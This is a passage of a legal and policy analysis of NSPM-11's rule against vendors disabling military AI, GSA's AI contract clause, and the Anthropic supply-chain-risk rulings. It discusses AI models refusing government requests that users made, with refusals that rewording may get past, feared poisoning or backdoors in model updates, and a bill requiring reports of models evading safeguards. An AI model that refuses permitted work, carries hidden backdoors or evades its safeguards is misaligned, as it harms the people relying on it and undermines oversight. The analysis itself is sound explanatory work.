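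The prototype agreements of 2025 raise a further problem because they were probably all "other transactions", to which the FAR's standard clauses do not apply. The parties to such agreements negotiate their own terms on changes, disputes and termination. OpenAI's agreement was an other transaction, and Anthropic used the same term when it announced its own that July. Google's and xAI's were probably other transactions too, since the Pentagon announced them together with Anthropic's and with the same $200 million ceiling.

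Section 3(b) fits these deals poorly because it orders the termination of "contracts" for default or convenience, which are FAR terms, and an other transaction is legally not a procurement contract. A company could therefore argue that section 3(b) does not cover its agreement. I don't expect that argument to prevent termination, because the Pentagon can use whatever exit the agreement provides, with or without a presidential order. What the company receives on termination would depend on the agreement, so the $10 million example above might turn out quite differently.

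The flexibility of other transactions also helps the Pentagon. Its lawyers could write section 2(c) into a new one without waiting for changes to the procurement rules, if the company agreed.

### The September and October deadlines

NSPM-11 set tasks due 90 and 120 days after Trump signed it, and several of them could determine what vendors have to promise.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Possible effect on vendors |
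|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Policy on AI in national security systems | Could define a "material" change and name an approver |
| September 3 | Classified annex | Could set stricter rules for sensitive systems |
| September 3 | Plan for more computing power, including secure government facilities | Could move models off vendors' machines |
| October 3 | New purchasing processes for models from several vendors | Could add section 2(c) to standard contracts |
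| October 3 | Standard testing methods, including "conformity verification" | Could help an agency check that a model is still the version it approved |
| October 3 | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Could set minimum security practices |

Little of this has been made public, but the agencies may still have met their deadlines. White House officials must review the testing methods and the joint strategy before publication, and the White House set no deadline for that review. Both could have been finished on October 3 and still be waiting for comments.

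As of early December 2026, no law firm or trade publication seems to have identified a published Pentagon clause that carries out section 2(c). Such a clause would fit naturally in the part of the Pentagon's procurement rules on information and supply-chain security. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) revised that part in July, as part of a broader effort to rewrite federal procurement rules. Individual contracts may already contain suitable terms, but outsiders cannot read them.

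Congress may also have trouble reading the contracts. On November 20, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged, and the order extends to subcontractors. A senator who asks an AI company what it promised about switching off its model may therefore get an answer that omits whatever the administration considers privileged.

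### The civilian clause on AI models

GSA, whose draft clause Tillipman criticized, has published the most detailed federal contract language on many of the same problems. Its clause is meant for purchases of large language models through GSA contracts. The military also buys through GSA, so the clause may apply to some Pentagon purchases. However, GSA began drafting it before NSPM-11 existed and did not write it to carry out section 2(c).

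The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March, soon after Hegseth's break with Anthropic. It would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to answer because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the vendor to retrain the model.

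In June, GSA proposed a narrower license. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a second draft that limited the license to the particular contract's purposes and the product's commercially available features. The draft also required the government to give written notice, and a chance to fix the problem, before terminating a contract over the administration's "unbiased AI principles". It appeared on June 17, twelve days after Trump signed NSPM-11, so civilian buyers were dropping their "any lawful purpose" language while the Pentagon was supposed to be adding it everywhere. The broad license does not seem to have returned in the final version.

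Companies still had many objections. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but said the obligations that would flow down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. The software trade group BSA wanted changes to the notification rules, among other things, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model’s authorship", and GSA largely agreed. In the final text, subcontractors have to accept the terms only if they handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

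GSA issued that text in late September, after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, and it took effect on October 19. It is a *class deviation*, a policy that departs from the existing regulation until GSA cancels it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add the text to existing contracts, but a vendor with a commercial contract would ordinarily have to agree.

The clause has two main provisions on changing models, which the technology writer Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, sets out:

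- Before a contractor replaces or retires a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the government try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- If a material change makes the model perform worse, makes it less truthful or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying the change.

Neither provision requires approval. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, so if the contractor takes three weeks to notice that an update made the model worse, the government may not hear about it until four weeks after the update. By then an agency could have relied on thousands of bad answers.

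When another company controls the model, the contractor has even less to do. It must pass on a retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to offer the successor once it is available. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On September 30, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire the model on November 30. A reseller that used its full five business days would have left the agency 54 days to test a replacement and move its work over.

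GSA's suspension provision lets the government stop using a model. The June draft allowed a suspension until the contractor had fixed performance problems, while the final clause allows one "at any time". If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to help pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value (up to $1 million on a $4 million order).

GSA's terms for commercial software licenses bar a supplier from suspending the government's rights on its own, even if it believes an agency has broken the license. The supplier must pursue its claim through the legal process and keep performing in the meantime. These terms are close to what Trump wanted from contracts, but they only forbid suspension and don't require suppliers to give up the ability to do it.

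| Vendor's action | Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 | GSA's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a model | Needs government knowledge and approval if the change is material | Must report harmful material changes within seven days of identifying them |
| Retires a model | Must lack the capability to prevent use | Must try to provide 15 or 30 days with the successor first |
| Suspends service in a dispute | Must lack the capability | Must keep performing while it pursues its claim |

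Copying GSA's clause into a Pentagon contract would therefore not satisfy section 2(c). In the spare-parts case, the vendor could install its slower filter overnight, tell the Army six days later and still comply with the clause, even though it had not asked the Army before degrading a system the Army depends on.

Parts of the clause would help anyway. The government may run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. An approval rule is of little use unless the agency can tell when a vendor has changed the model, and these tests could help it do so. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot use its online terms to take back what it gave the government in the contract.

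Civilian and military buyers differ even more clearly in which companies they buy from. In October, GSA expanded its government-wide agreement with Anthropic, offering agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. The Pentagon had left Anthropic out of its classified agreements in May.

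### Contract templates for ideological neutrality

The Pentagon published contract language for AI in October 2026, but it concerned ideological neutrality rather than vendors disabling or changing models. John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders a memo on the subject on October 20. The memo carried out Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", which requires large language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and not to favor "ideological dogmas".

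*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates attached to the memo. The office that needs the AI uses one to choose how much information it wants from vendors. Another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third provides language for the contract. The White House policy is mandatory, but officials may adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks.

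The guidance also notes that a contractor further from the original developer will know less about the model. Section 2(c) has the same problem, because a reseller that learns about changes from the developer's website can hardly promise that a model won't change.

The neutrality requirements are also linked to section 3(b) through section 2's ban on ideological bias. A vendor whose model repeatedly failed these requirements could have its contract terminated under the memorandum. If the contract includes the new templates, failing to meet their terms could also be a breach, which would make termination for default possible.

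Similar contract templates for section 2(c) could be slow to arrive. Trump signed the neutrality order in July 2025, the White House budget office issued its guidance that December, and Tenaglia's memo came ten months later. At the same pace, templates for NSPM-11 would arrive in the fall of 2027. The Pentagon could move faster, and the dispute with Anthropic gives it a reason to.

### What Congress might add

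In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would put some of AI companies' duties into law. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. The four developers with 2025 agreements worth up to $200 million each would meet that threshold if it applies to the maximum value, but perhaps not if it applies only to actual spending. The rules would probably not cover a small company whose model runs one critical system.

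Covered companies would have to describe their security measures and tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights and training. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate.

The bill sets shorter deadlines for urgent matters. A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. It would have seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model, starting when it found that the problem was material. According to Vincent's account, the bill also requires reports on suspected material incidents that affect a system's "availability", which could cover an outage the vendor caused.

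Banks said the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats", while Gillibrand was more concerned that the military was deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". Both goals differ somewhat from Trump's in section 2(c), since a company could report everything on time and still keep the ability to switch off its model. But an agency that knows who has access to the weights can better judge whether a vendor could tamper with them. Unlike NSPM-11, a law would also bind companies directly and remain in force after a change of president.

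If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Congress usually handles proposals like this in the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. It used the fiscal 2026 act to order a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, and the fiscal 2027 act would be the obvious place for the reporting rules or a statutory version of section 2(c).

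## Whether a developer can switch off a deployed model

The contract terms now available mostly require a vendor to keep a model running or to give notice when it changes one. Whether the vendor is technically able to stop the model anyway depends on where the model runs.

A deployed model needs a copy of its weights, computers to run them, software that passes questions in and answers out, and a way for users to log in. Anyone who controls one of these has a *kill switch*. A company that controls none of them cannot stop the model, even if its contract gives it the right to.

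### Three places a model can run

Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude reach a model on computers that the developer owns or rents. An agency can do the same, with software that sends each question over the internet along with a *key*, a long password that identifies the account. The developer's servers send back an answer, and the weights stay on those servers. To cut the agency off, an employee cancels the key, and the servers reject the next request. The developer can do this to a whole department or to one analyst, and can reverse it a minute later. It can also read the questions, since they arrive on its machines. Business customers can often get the developer to promise not to keep or read them, but it would still be able to.

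Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies also run *government regions*, groups of data centers reserved for public agencies and their contractors. Here the developer typically gives the cloud company a copy of the weights, and the cloud company runs the model and sells access to it. The agency's account is with the cloud company, so the developer has no key to cancel. The developer usually can't see the agency's questions, though it may get usage totals for billing. To stop the model, the developer would have to ask the cloud company to withdraw it, and the cloud company may have promised the agency to keep it available. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work on cloud systems, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

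A developer can sometimes still switch off a model that runs in a government cloud region. If the developer rents machines there and runs its own service on them, it keeps administrator access and can cut off users as easily as if it owned the machines. Google has its own cloud, so an agency that uses Gemini there depends on one company for both the model and the machines.

A developer cannot send a shutdown command to a model on an isolated classified network, because the network has no connection to the public internet. A copy of the weights is stored on computers inside the network, and staff bring in new software through controlled transfers. The network's administrators, who may be government employees or contractors with security clearances, can stop the model. The developer cannot see what the model is doing unless someone sends records out. An isolated network may still run on another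 company's machines. Amazon, for example, operates cloud regions for classified data that are separate from the internet.

| | Developer's computers | Government cloud region | Isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the working copy of the weights | Developer | Usually the cloud company | Agency or its contractor |
| Who can revoke access | Developer or agency | Cloud company or agency | Network administrators |
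| What the developer can see | Questions and answers, unless it limits itself | Usually usage totals at most | Nothing, unless someone sends records out |
| How the developer could stop the model | Cancel the key | Ask the cloud company to withdraw it | No direct way |

A vendor can still build in an off switch that works without a network connection. Business software often checks a license file that has an expiry date. If a model relies on a 90-day file and the vendor refuses to issue another, the model stops on day 91. Encryption can have the same effect. A developer worried about theft might encrypt the weights so that they load only with a code it supplies. If the system needs a new code at every restart, the developer can keep the model from restarting by withholding the code. An agency can check for both features by setting the clock on a test copy forward a year, restarting it with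 the network disconnected and seeing whether it still answers. Nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon's version of Claude had either feature.

In that record, only the government shut down Claude. After Trump's post of February 27, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its platform for offering AI to other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to keep its staff from reaching Anthropic's tools. By the end of the following week, Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The military worries about who could block a model because blocking takes minutes, while replacing a model that people use in their work takes much longer.

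### Michael's warning and Anthropic's answer

Michael's memo of March 2 was the only analysis behind Hegseth's designation of Anthropic. He warned mainly that the company would make Claude "stop working", or change its behavior, during an operation "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed". He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

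Michael did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this. The US District Court found no description, even at a high level, of a technical way for the company to disable or affect Claude during an operation. But in a March 17 declaration, eight days after Anthropic sued, Michael repeated the warning in stronger terms. He called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the Pentagon's use of Claude, or even shut it off, before or during a military operation.

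Anthropic answered with a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He stated that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after handing it over.

According to Ramasamy, a deployed model does not drift either. It is static, meaning that its weights stay the same however many questions people ask it. Its knowledge does go out of date, but Anthropic has no part in that. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. To change one, it has to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement. Before deployment, government and cloud testers try the new model on prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic answers the testers' questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

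Ramasamy works for a company that expected the government's actions to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But the Pentagon and its contractors controlled the machines, and the department had begun an audit of its installed Anthropic software for "malicious or unintended" intrusions. Its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing, and they offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account. The court therefore treated the account as undisputed, which is weaker than confirmation from an expert who had inspected the servers. Still, the department had access to the machines and every reason to look for a kill switch, so it is hard to believe that it would have kept quiet if it had found one.

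The declaration covers only Anthropic and the models it supplied for national security systems. It is not evidence that Palantir or Amazon lacked a way to stop Claude, or that Anthropic could not cut off customers of its ordinary commercial service.

### How the government's argument changed

Michael signed another declaration on March 24, a week after the first. It had a section on Anthropic's "Access to and Control of" its model on the department's systems, but he no longer claimed that the company might shut Claude off and discussed only the risk from future updates.

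That summer, the government's lawyers wrote that whether Anthropic had real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a new version before delivering it.

The Pentagon has much more control over the risk of a poisoned new version than it would over a remote switch. If Anthropic had a remote switch, it could use it at any time, perhaps in the middle of a battle. A poisoned version would do nothing until the department had tested, approved and installed it, and the department could refuse to install it and keep using the old one. The US District Court noted that the Pentagon did not dispute its control over when new models go into use, and concluded that worries about future versions could not justify acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

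The change may have an innocent explanation. Michael could have believed the switch existed, then corrected himself after learning how Claude's deployment worked. In that case, though, the formal finding of March 3 rested mainly on a technical mistake that Anthropic, in the court's words, "could have readily dispelled" if anyone had asked. The Pentagon's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment for such a designation, but Michael wrote this one himself while negotiating with Anthropic over the contract.

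### The California ruling of August 27

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining case against Anthropic in particular was about whether it could trust the company.

Lin's ruling concerned the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. Congress created that power in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. Lin read the law as covering covert acts by an adversary, such as planting malicious code, and thought that a supplier did not become an adversary by asking questions or by arguing openly and stubbornly over contract terms.

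She also considered whether Anthropic might sabotage a later version. She wrote that many suppliers of defense software could try to slip something harmful into an update, so being able to do this did not set Anthropic apart. The government needed some reason to suspect that the company would do it, and she found none.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain to congressional committees which ones he considered. His letters to the committees did not discuss such measures. An obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with that.

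Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the designation and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government had already conceded that no statute authorized that order. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

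Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the parallel case, objected the next day. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This objection applies even if nobody can turn the model off remotely, because a commander can still be unsure whether it will do a job. A similar argument won in Washington a month later.

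### The Washington ruling of September 25

Hegseth made the other designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge it in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The judges declined in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

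At the May 19 hearing, two of the three judges seemed more worried about the nature of the technology than about whether a developer could switch it off. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Lin later reasoned that Claude's competitors shared this trait, so it was a poor reason to exclude only Claude.

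Katsas and Rao upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. He gave three main grounds:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
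- A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

None of these grounds requires Anthropic to have access to a deployed model. The restrictions come with the model when the department installs it, and the dispute over the operation was about what the contract allowed. So the government won this case on the model's behavior and the company's terms. Katsas did not include Michael's original warning about a shutdown among the reasons he gave at the start of his opinion.

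Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterward. The court accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion. The majority also wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how "to balance the competing risks". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes this passage.

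Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reason reports that she concluded the statute did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide whether the action also violated the First Amendment.

### How both rulings can stand

Each court ruled on only one of Hegseth's two designations. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive review of exclusions under section 4713, with a deadline of 60 days after notice. It did not do so for section 3252, so Anthropic could challenge that designation in a federal trial court. The two laws also define supply-chain risk differently.

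| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" a national security system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" a covered technology product or its information |
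| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The wording of section 4713 helps the government. The term "any person" covers a developer that means no harm, and training a model to decline some tasks is arguably manipulating its design so as to deny some of its uses. It is much harder to call the same developer an adversary that subverts a system.

Anthropic disputes this reading in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which argues that Congress aimed section 4713 at intentional sabotage by hostile actors. Lawyers often interpret a catch-all phrase by the items before it, and here those include sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that "manipulate" means something sinister too. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different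 kind of threat.

Both courts asked whether the government had acted because of what Anthropic said, so the difference in wording does not explain their disagreement over free speech. Both also looked at the timing. Katsas noted that Anthropic had called for limits on military AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon kept doing business with it until Amodei finally refused the "all lawful uses" term on February 26. Lin noted that the company had held its contractual position through months of cordial private negotiation, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei defended that position in public. Amodei's February 26 statement was both the final refusal and the public criticism, so one can't tell from its date which of the two provoked Hegseth.

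Lin's other reason, which seems stronger than the timing, was that the government said in a court filing that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the supposed danger by signing, which weakens the claim that its refusal to sign was the whole problem. The D.C. Circuit could answer that a refusal can reduce trust even if a signature would not fully restore it. Katsas did not treat Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling" as decisive, because the same post also complained about the missing contract term.

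Both orders can remain in force without the courts resolving these differences, because neither the D.C. Circuit nor a trial judge in California has to follow the other, and the orders don't require the government to do contradictory things. Lin's ruling removes one designation and the wider bans, while the other designation still allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracts. That is why GSA could expand its civilian agreement with Anthropic in October while the Pentagon continued to exclude the company.

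Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. An agency head may delay notice for an urgent national security reason, but Anthropic denies there was one.

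The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

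If the Washington ruling survives, it will also matter for NSPM-11. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is reasonable. A vendor that kept a working remote switch and refused to give it up would be an easier target under section 4713 than Anthropic, which had no switch. But under Lin's reading of section 3252, the government would also need grounds to think the vendor was an adversary likely to use the switch covertly.

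### Which deployments section 2(c) changes

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 applies whether or not an agency suspects a vendor of wrongdoing. It makes the most difference where the developer runs the model on its own computers. If "capability" is read literally, agencies have to stop using the developer's computers for any such model they depend on. If they instead accept a promise not to use that capability, the model can stay where it is, but the developer can still switch it off.

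In a government cloud region, the developer may already be unable to stop the model, but the cloud company can, and the rule covers any "commercial entity". An agency could reduce this problem by keeping its own copy of the weights and arranging to run it on a second company's machines. A shutdown by either company would then interrupt the work but not end it. The developer would have to agree to hand over the weights, its most valuable asset, and the agency would need to practice moving the model before relying on this arrangement.

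If government staff ran a model on government machines on an isolated network, it already met the rule against vendors switching off models before Trump signed it, provided the model had no expiring license or withheld code. The agency needs to test for both and ensure that vendors' employees don't hold the only administrator accounts.

The Pentagon's classified use of Claude had met much of this standard too. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not disable the models it had delivered, so the rule against vendors disabling AI was unnecessary for the developer whose conduct had inspired it. The rule could still require changes from the other companies involved. Amazon hosted Claude for the military through its cloud business and owned at least a tenth of Anthropic, according to the disclosure in Anthropic's brief. Amazon's minority stake does not let Anthropic give it orders, but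 an agency checking who could stop a model should examine the host as closely as the developer.

Contractors' own tools are a less obvious case. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Lin's court the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. If Claude runs on Anthropic's computers, Anthropic can cut the contractor off. The finished software would keep working, but a military unit might have to wait longer for an urgent repair to it. Section 2(c) leaves open whether the unit "depends on" Claude in that situation.

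## Whether usage limits and refusals count as preventing use

A developer that cannot switch off a military model can still limit what the military does with it. It can write limits into the contract, train the model to decline some requests, or run a filter that blocks them. Hegseth's complaint about "veto power" was about Anthropic's contract. Michael also worried about refusals, and the D.C. Circuit counted both against the company.

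Suppose an analyst asks a model to go through purchased phone records and list everyone who attended a protest. If only the contract forbids this, the model produces the list and the agency has broken the contract. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, it returns a refusal instead of the list. A filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs and outputs, so it can block the list even when the model would have produced it.

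| | Contract limit | Trained refusal | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the agreement | In the weights | In software around the model |
| Whether it stops the request | No | Usually, though rewording may get past it | Yes, if someone has set it to block |
| Who can change it after delivery | Both parties, by agreement | Whoever can retrain the model | Whoever runs the filter |

Under Section 2(c), no vendor may have the capability to "prevent use of" a system the military depends on. The memorandum doesn't mention usage limits, refusals or filters, so agencies have to decide whether the phrase covers these restrictions.

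### Limits that exist only in the contract

Anthropic could not enforce its two limits on Pentagon work or see whether anyone was following them, so it is hard to call them a capability to prevent anything. If an officer had ignored them, the model would still have answered him. The rule is also about preventing use of "an AI system", and a ban on two uses leaves the system available for everything else.

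The administration also had wording that explicitly targeted usage limits. In a January memo, Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. Trump could have included the same phrase in NSPM-11 five months later but did not.

The opposing argument is that agencies mostly keep their contracts, so a clause that forbids a use will usually prevent it. The developer may also have some leverage if an agency ignores the clause. Courts rarely order the federal government to honor a contract, but the companies that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy were platform companies such as Palantir, and Anthropic could presumably have ended their licenses. Trump's stated purpose also supports this argument. He promises "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most" in the opening section of the White House text, and a commander doesn't have that confidence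 if a lawyer says the contract rules out a mission.

Whether usage limits count as preventing use depends largely on whether an agency takes "capability" to mean technical ability or legal entitlement. Anthropic's limits gave it no technical ability to prevent use. But an agency that accepts a vendor's promise not to suspend a service as sufficient is relying on the legal meaning, and a right to forbid certain uses is also a legal entitlement. An agency that wants this easier way of complying with section 2(c) should therefore expect to argue about usage limits too.

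The D.C. Circuit's September ruling interpreted a different law, but government lawyers will probably borrow its definitions. According to CCIA, the majority took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", and held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. A usage limit easily fits that meaning of "deny", but the statute also requires the denial to result from manipulating the product at some stage, such as its design or operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas made this connection by finding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". He thus treated a disagreement over the contract as a reason to fear what the company might do to the model.

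Henderson thought the majority's definition went much too far. She wrote that under it, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the department finds unreasonable. Her objection also applies to a broad reading of NSPM-11. Almost every software license restricts something, and if every restriction counted as a capability to prevent use, agencies would have to renegotiate the licenses for most of the software containing AI that they depend on.

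Amodei had presented the limits partly as product warnings. In a January 15 email, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he told the department that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The limit on autonomous weapons reads like such a warning, similar to the maximum load marked on a crane. The surveillance limit fits that description only in part. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it also said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

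This distinction didn't matter to the Pentagon. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarizes the department's position as being that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. On that view, even a purely technical warning is an intrusion if the company makes it binding.

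### What the other developers agreed to

Vincent reported that the eight companies that signed agreements in May accepted deployment on classified networks "for lawful operational use". If their contracts contain nothing else on the subject, they prohibit only uses that are already illegal, so the question of whether usage limits prevent use does not arise. But the phrase permits use without requiring the model to comply with requests, so a company could license its model for targeting and deliver one that refuses to discuss targets. For Oracle and Amazon, which mainly supply computing, a promise to keep the servers running would matter more.

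Google is one of the eight, and the phrase is the main thing on record about its terms for classified work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the investigative news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. They cover the 2025 prototype agreements with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to build tools for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". The only contract in the set that concerns deployment on classified networks is OpenAI's. In September the government had not yet handed over the equivalent papers for the others, which would show whether Google kept any limits of its own.

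OpenAI has been more open about its terms, but its disclosures have not settled the arguments. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept putting ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", which would have prevented OpenAI from adding restrictions for moral or even technical reasons.

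OpenAI published part of the contract for its late-February classified deal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause requiring any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws. The clause also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". The last few words are awkward, but they seem to tie the ban to existing law.

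Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* argues that a promise to obey the law would not prevent domestic mass surveillance that the Pentagon considers lawful. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" implies that it considers some of this surveillance lawful.

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, described a stronger limit, saying that the agreement doesn't permit analyzing bulk data about Americans that was bought from brokers. His colleague Katrina Mulligan said the department has no domestic surveillance authorities. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* disputes her claim by noting that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the department, told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data. If Barak is right about the contract, OpenAI kept a limit that goes beyond the law and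 has the same problem under section 2(c) that Anthropic would have had. That problem doesn't arise if the critics are right that the contract has no such limit.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that intelligence agencies could not use the models without a "follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That restriction would be broader than Anthropic's, because it would exclude whole organizations, including the National Security Agency, whereas Anthropic had excluded two activities. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he doesn't believe the provision is in the contract. Anthropic partly funds the political group Carson co-founded, so he is not neutral. But his doubt is understandable, because it would be odd for the Pentagon to fight Anthropic over exceptions during a war and then agree to bar its own intelligence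 analysts from using a replacement.

### Refusals trained into the model

An "all lawful uses" term does not remove a refusal already trained into a model's weights. The D.C. Circuit described two ways Anthropic builds in such refusals. The company has disabled some specific tasks, such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it trains Claude on a written "constitution" of general principles. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" as an example of such a principle.

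Refusals are harder to predict when a model follows general principles than when it follows a list of banned tasks. A buyer can test whether a model will explain how to make nerve gas, but it is much harder to test every request the model might refuse as more harmful than helpful, particularly for a military, whose work includes harming the enemy.

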